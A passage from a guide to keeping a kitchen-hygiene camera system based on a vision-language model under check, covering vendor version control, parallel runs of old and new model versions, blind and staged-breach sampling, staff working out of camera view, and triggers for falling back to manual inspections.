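A change that seems to affect one rule can affect others. If an operator adds a sentence about beards to a shared prompt, the model's answers about sinks may also change. Each retest should include some new clips so that the test set stays independent.

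When a vision-language model runs on a vendor's server, the vendor can change the model without changing anything in the kitchen. The contract should therefore let the chain stay on a fixed version and require the vendor to give notice of any update and keep the old version available long enough for the chain to compare the two.

### Running the old and new versions together

In a parallel run, both versions process the same live footage, and only the old one sends alerts. Reviewers can then concentrate on the clips where the two disagree. Suppose the chain does this for two weeks, or 140,000 clips, and the versions disagree on 1,200. Reviewers label those clips without knowing which version flagged which:

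| | Real breaches | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Only the new version flags | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The new version is right on 870 of the disputed clips (810 + 60) and the old one on 330, so a vendor could truthfully report that accuracy improved. The new version produces 570 fewer false alerts, but it also catches 30 fewer breaches. If the footage contained 1,400 breaches and the old version caught 1,260 of them, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to about 88%.

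Most managers would accept that trade for hair prompts, but for a rule about raw meat, the chain should probably refuse the update or lower the threshold and test again. The comparison takes about 40 hours of review at two minutes a clip. It can't reveal breaches that both versions missed, so the chain still needs to review samples of unflagged footage.

### Blind samples that can detect a decline

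Drift can also happen when nobody has deliberately changed anything, so the chain needs regular checks as well. Each month, reviewers could label a random set of clips without seeing the system's results. This measures false alerts well, because most clips are compliant, but it measures misses poorly. If 1% of clips show a breach, a thousand clips contain about ten breaches, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75%.

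Staged breaches can fill the gap. Twice a quarter in each of the 40 canteens, a volunteer could stand at the bench for a minute without a hairnet, handling food that nobody will eat. The alert reviewers wouldn't know the time in advance. That gives 80 known breaches a quarter. The chain might investigate if the system misses 15 or more. If its sensitivity is still 90%, this would happen in about 1% of quarters. If sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the check would catch the decline more than 90% of the time, provided the misses are independent.

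If the chain tested the system in May, it should schedule another check for early winter, and the approval should lapse if nobody does that check.

### Staff who learn where the camera looks

Inspectors can't tell from staged breaches at the bench whether the cooks have started working somewhere else. In the shadow trial, 10 of the 40 breaches happened out of view, and the system caught 80% of the other 30, which was 60% of all breaches. If inspectors repeat the trial a year later and 20 of 40 breaches happen out of view, the system will catch only 40% of all breaches, even if it still catches 80% of those in view.

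This would look like progress in the alert counts, so the chain should compare them with findings from unannounced visits and with sales. If a canteen sells 300 salads at lunch and the bench camera shows only ten minutes of chopping, someone is preparing salad elsewhere. Another sign is a camera that turns slightly towards the wall each week, which the chain can detect by comparing the camera's view with a reference image.

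Cooks may be working out of view for an innocent reason, such as a bench that is too small or a dislike of being filmed for eight hours. The manager should ask them before moving the camera, and should not treat working out of view as a breach in itself. Extra cameras may help, but they raise the data-protection question of how much filming is necessary. The alternative is to narrow the intended-use statement and inspect the hidden area in person.

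### When to stop and return to manual checks

If the chain waits for a problem before deciding what is serious enough to stop the system, the people who bought it will be tempted to keep it running. These triggers are illustrative:

| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| System misses 15 or more of 80 staged breaches | Stop using the item to draft findings or choose visits; managers check hair in person |
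| One canteen has no usable view for more than 20% of working hours in a week | Mark those hours "not judged" and visit the canteen |
| One group of workers receives false alerts at more than twice the average rate | Stop drafting findings on that item |
| Vendor changes the model without notice | Stop drafting findings on all items until a parallel run is complete |
| Manager disciplines a cook on an unreviewed alert | Withdraw the penalty and stop alerts about individuals at that canteen |

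The hygiene manager should be able to suspend an item without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. Restarting it should be harder and require someone to find the cause, correct it and pass the relevant test again.

Manual checks work as a fallback only if staff still know how to do them. The shift manager could check the hair of everyone at the bench at the start of the shift and twice during the lunch rush, and sign a short log. The chain should practise this for a day each quarter with the alerts switched off. If it has cut supervisors' hours because the cameras seemed to do their job, the drill will show that nobody is left to do the checks.

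After suspending the system, the chain also has to review earlier results. If the system passed its check on 1 March and failed on 1 June, it could have got worse at any time in between, so the review has to cover three months of findings. Monthly checks would have limited that to about four weeks. The chain should therefore run the most frequent checks on the items where mistakes would be hardest to undo.
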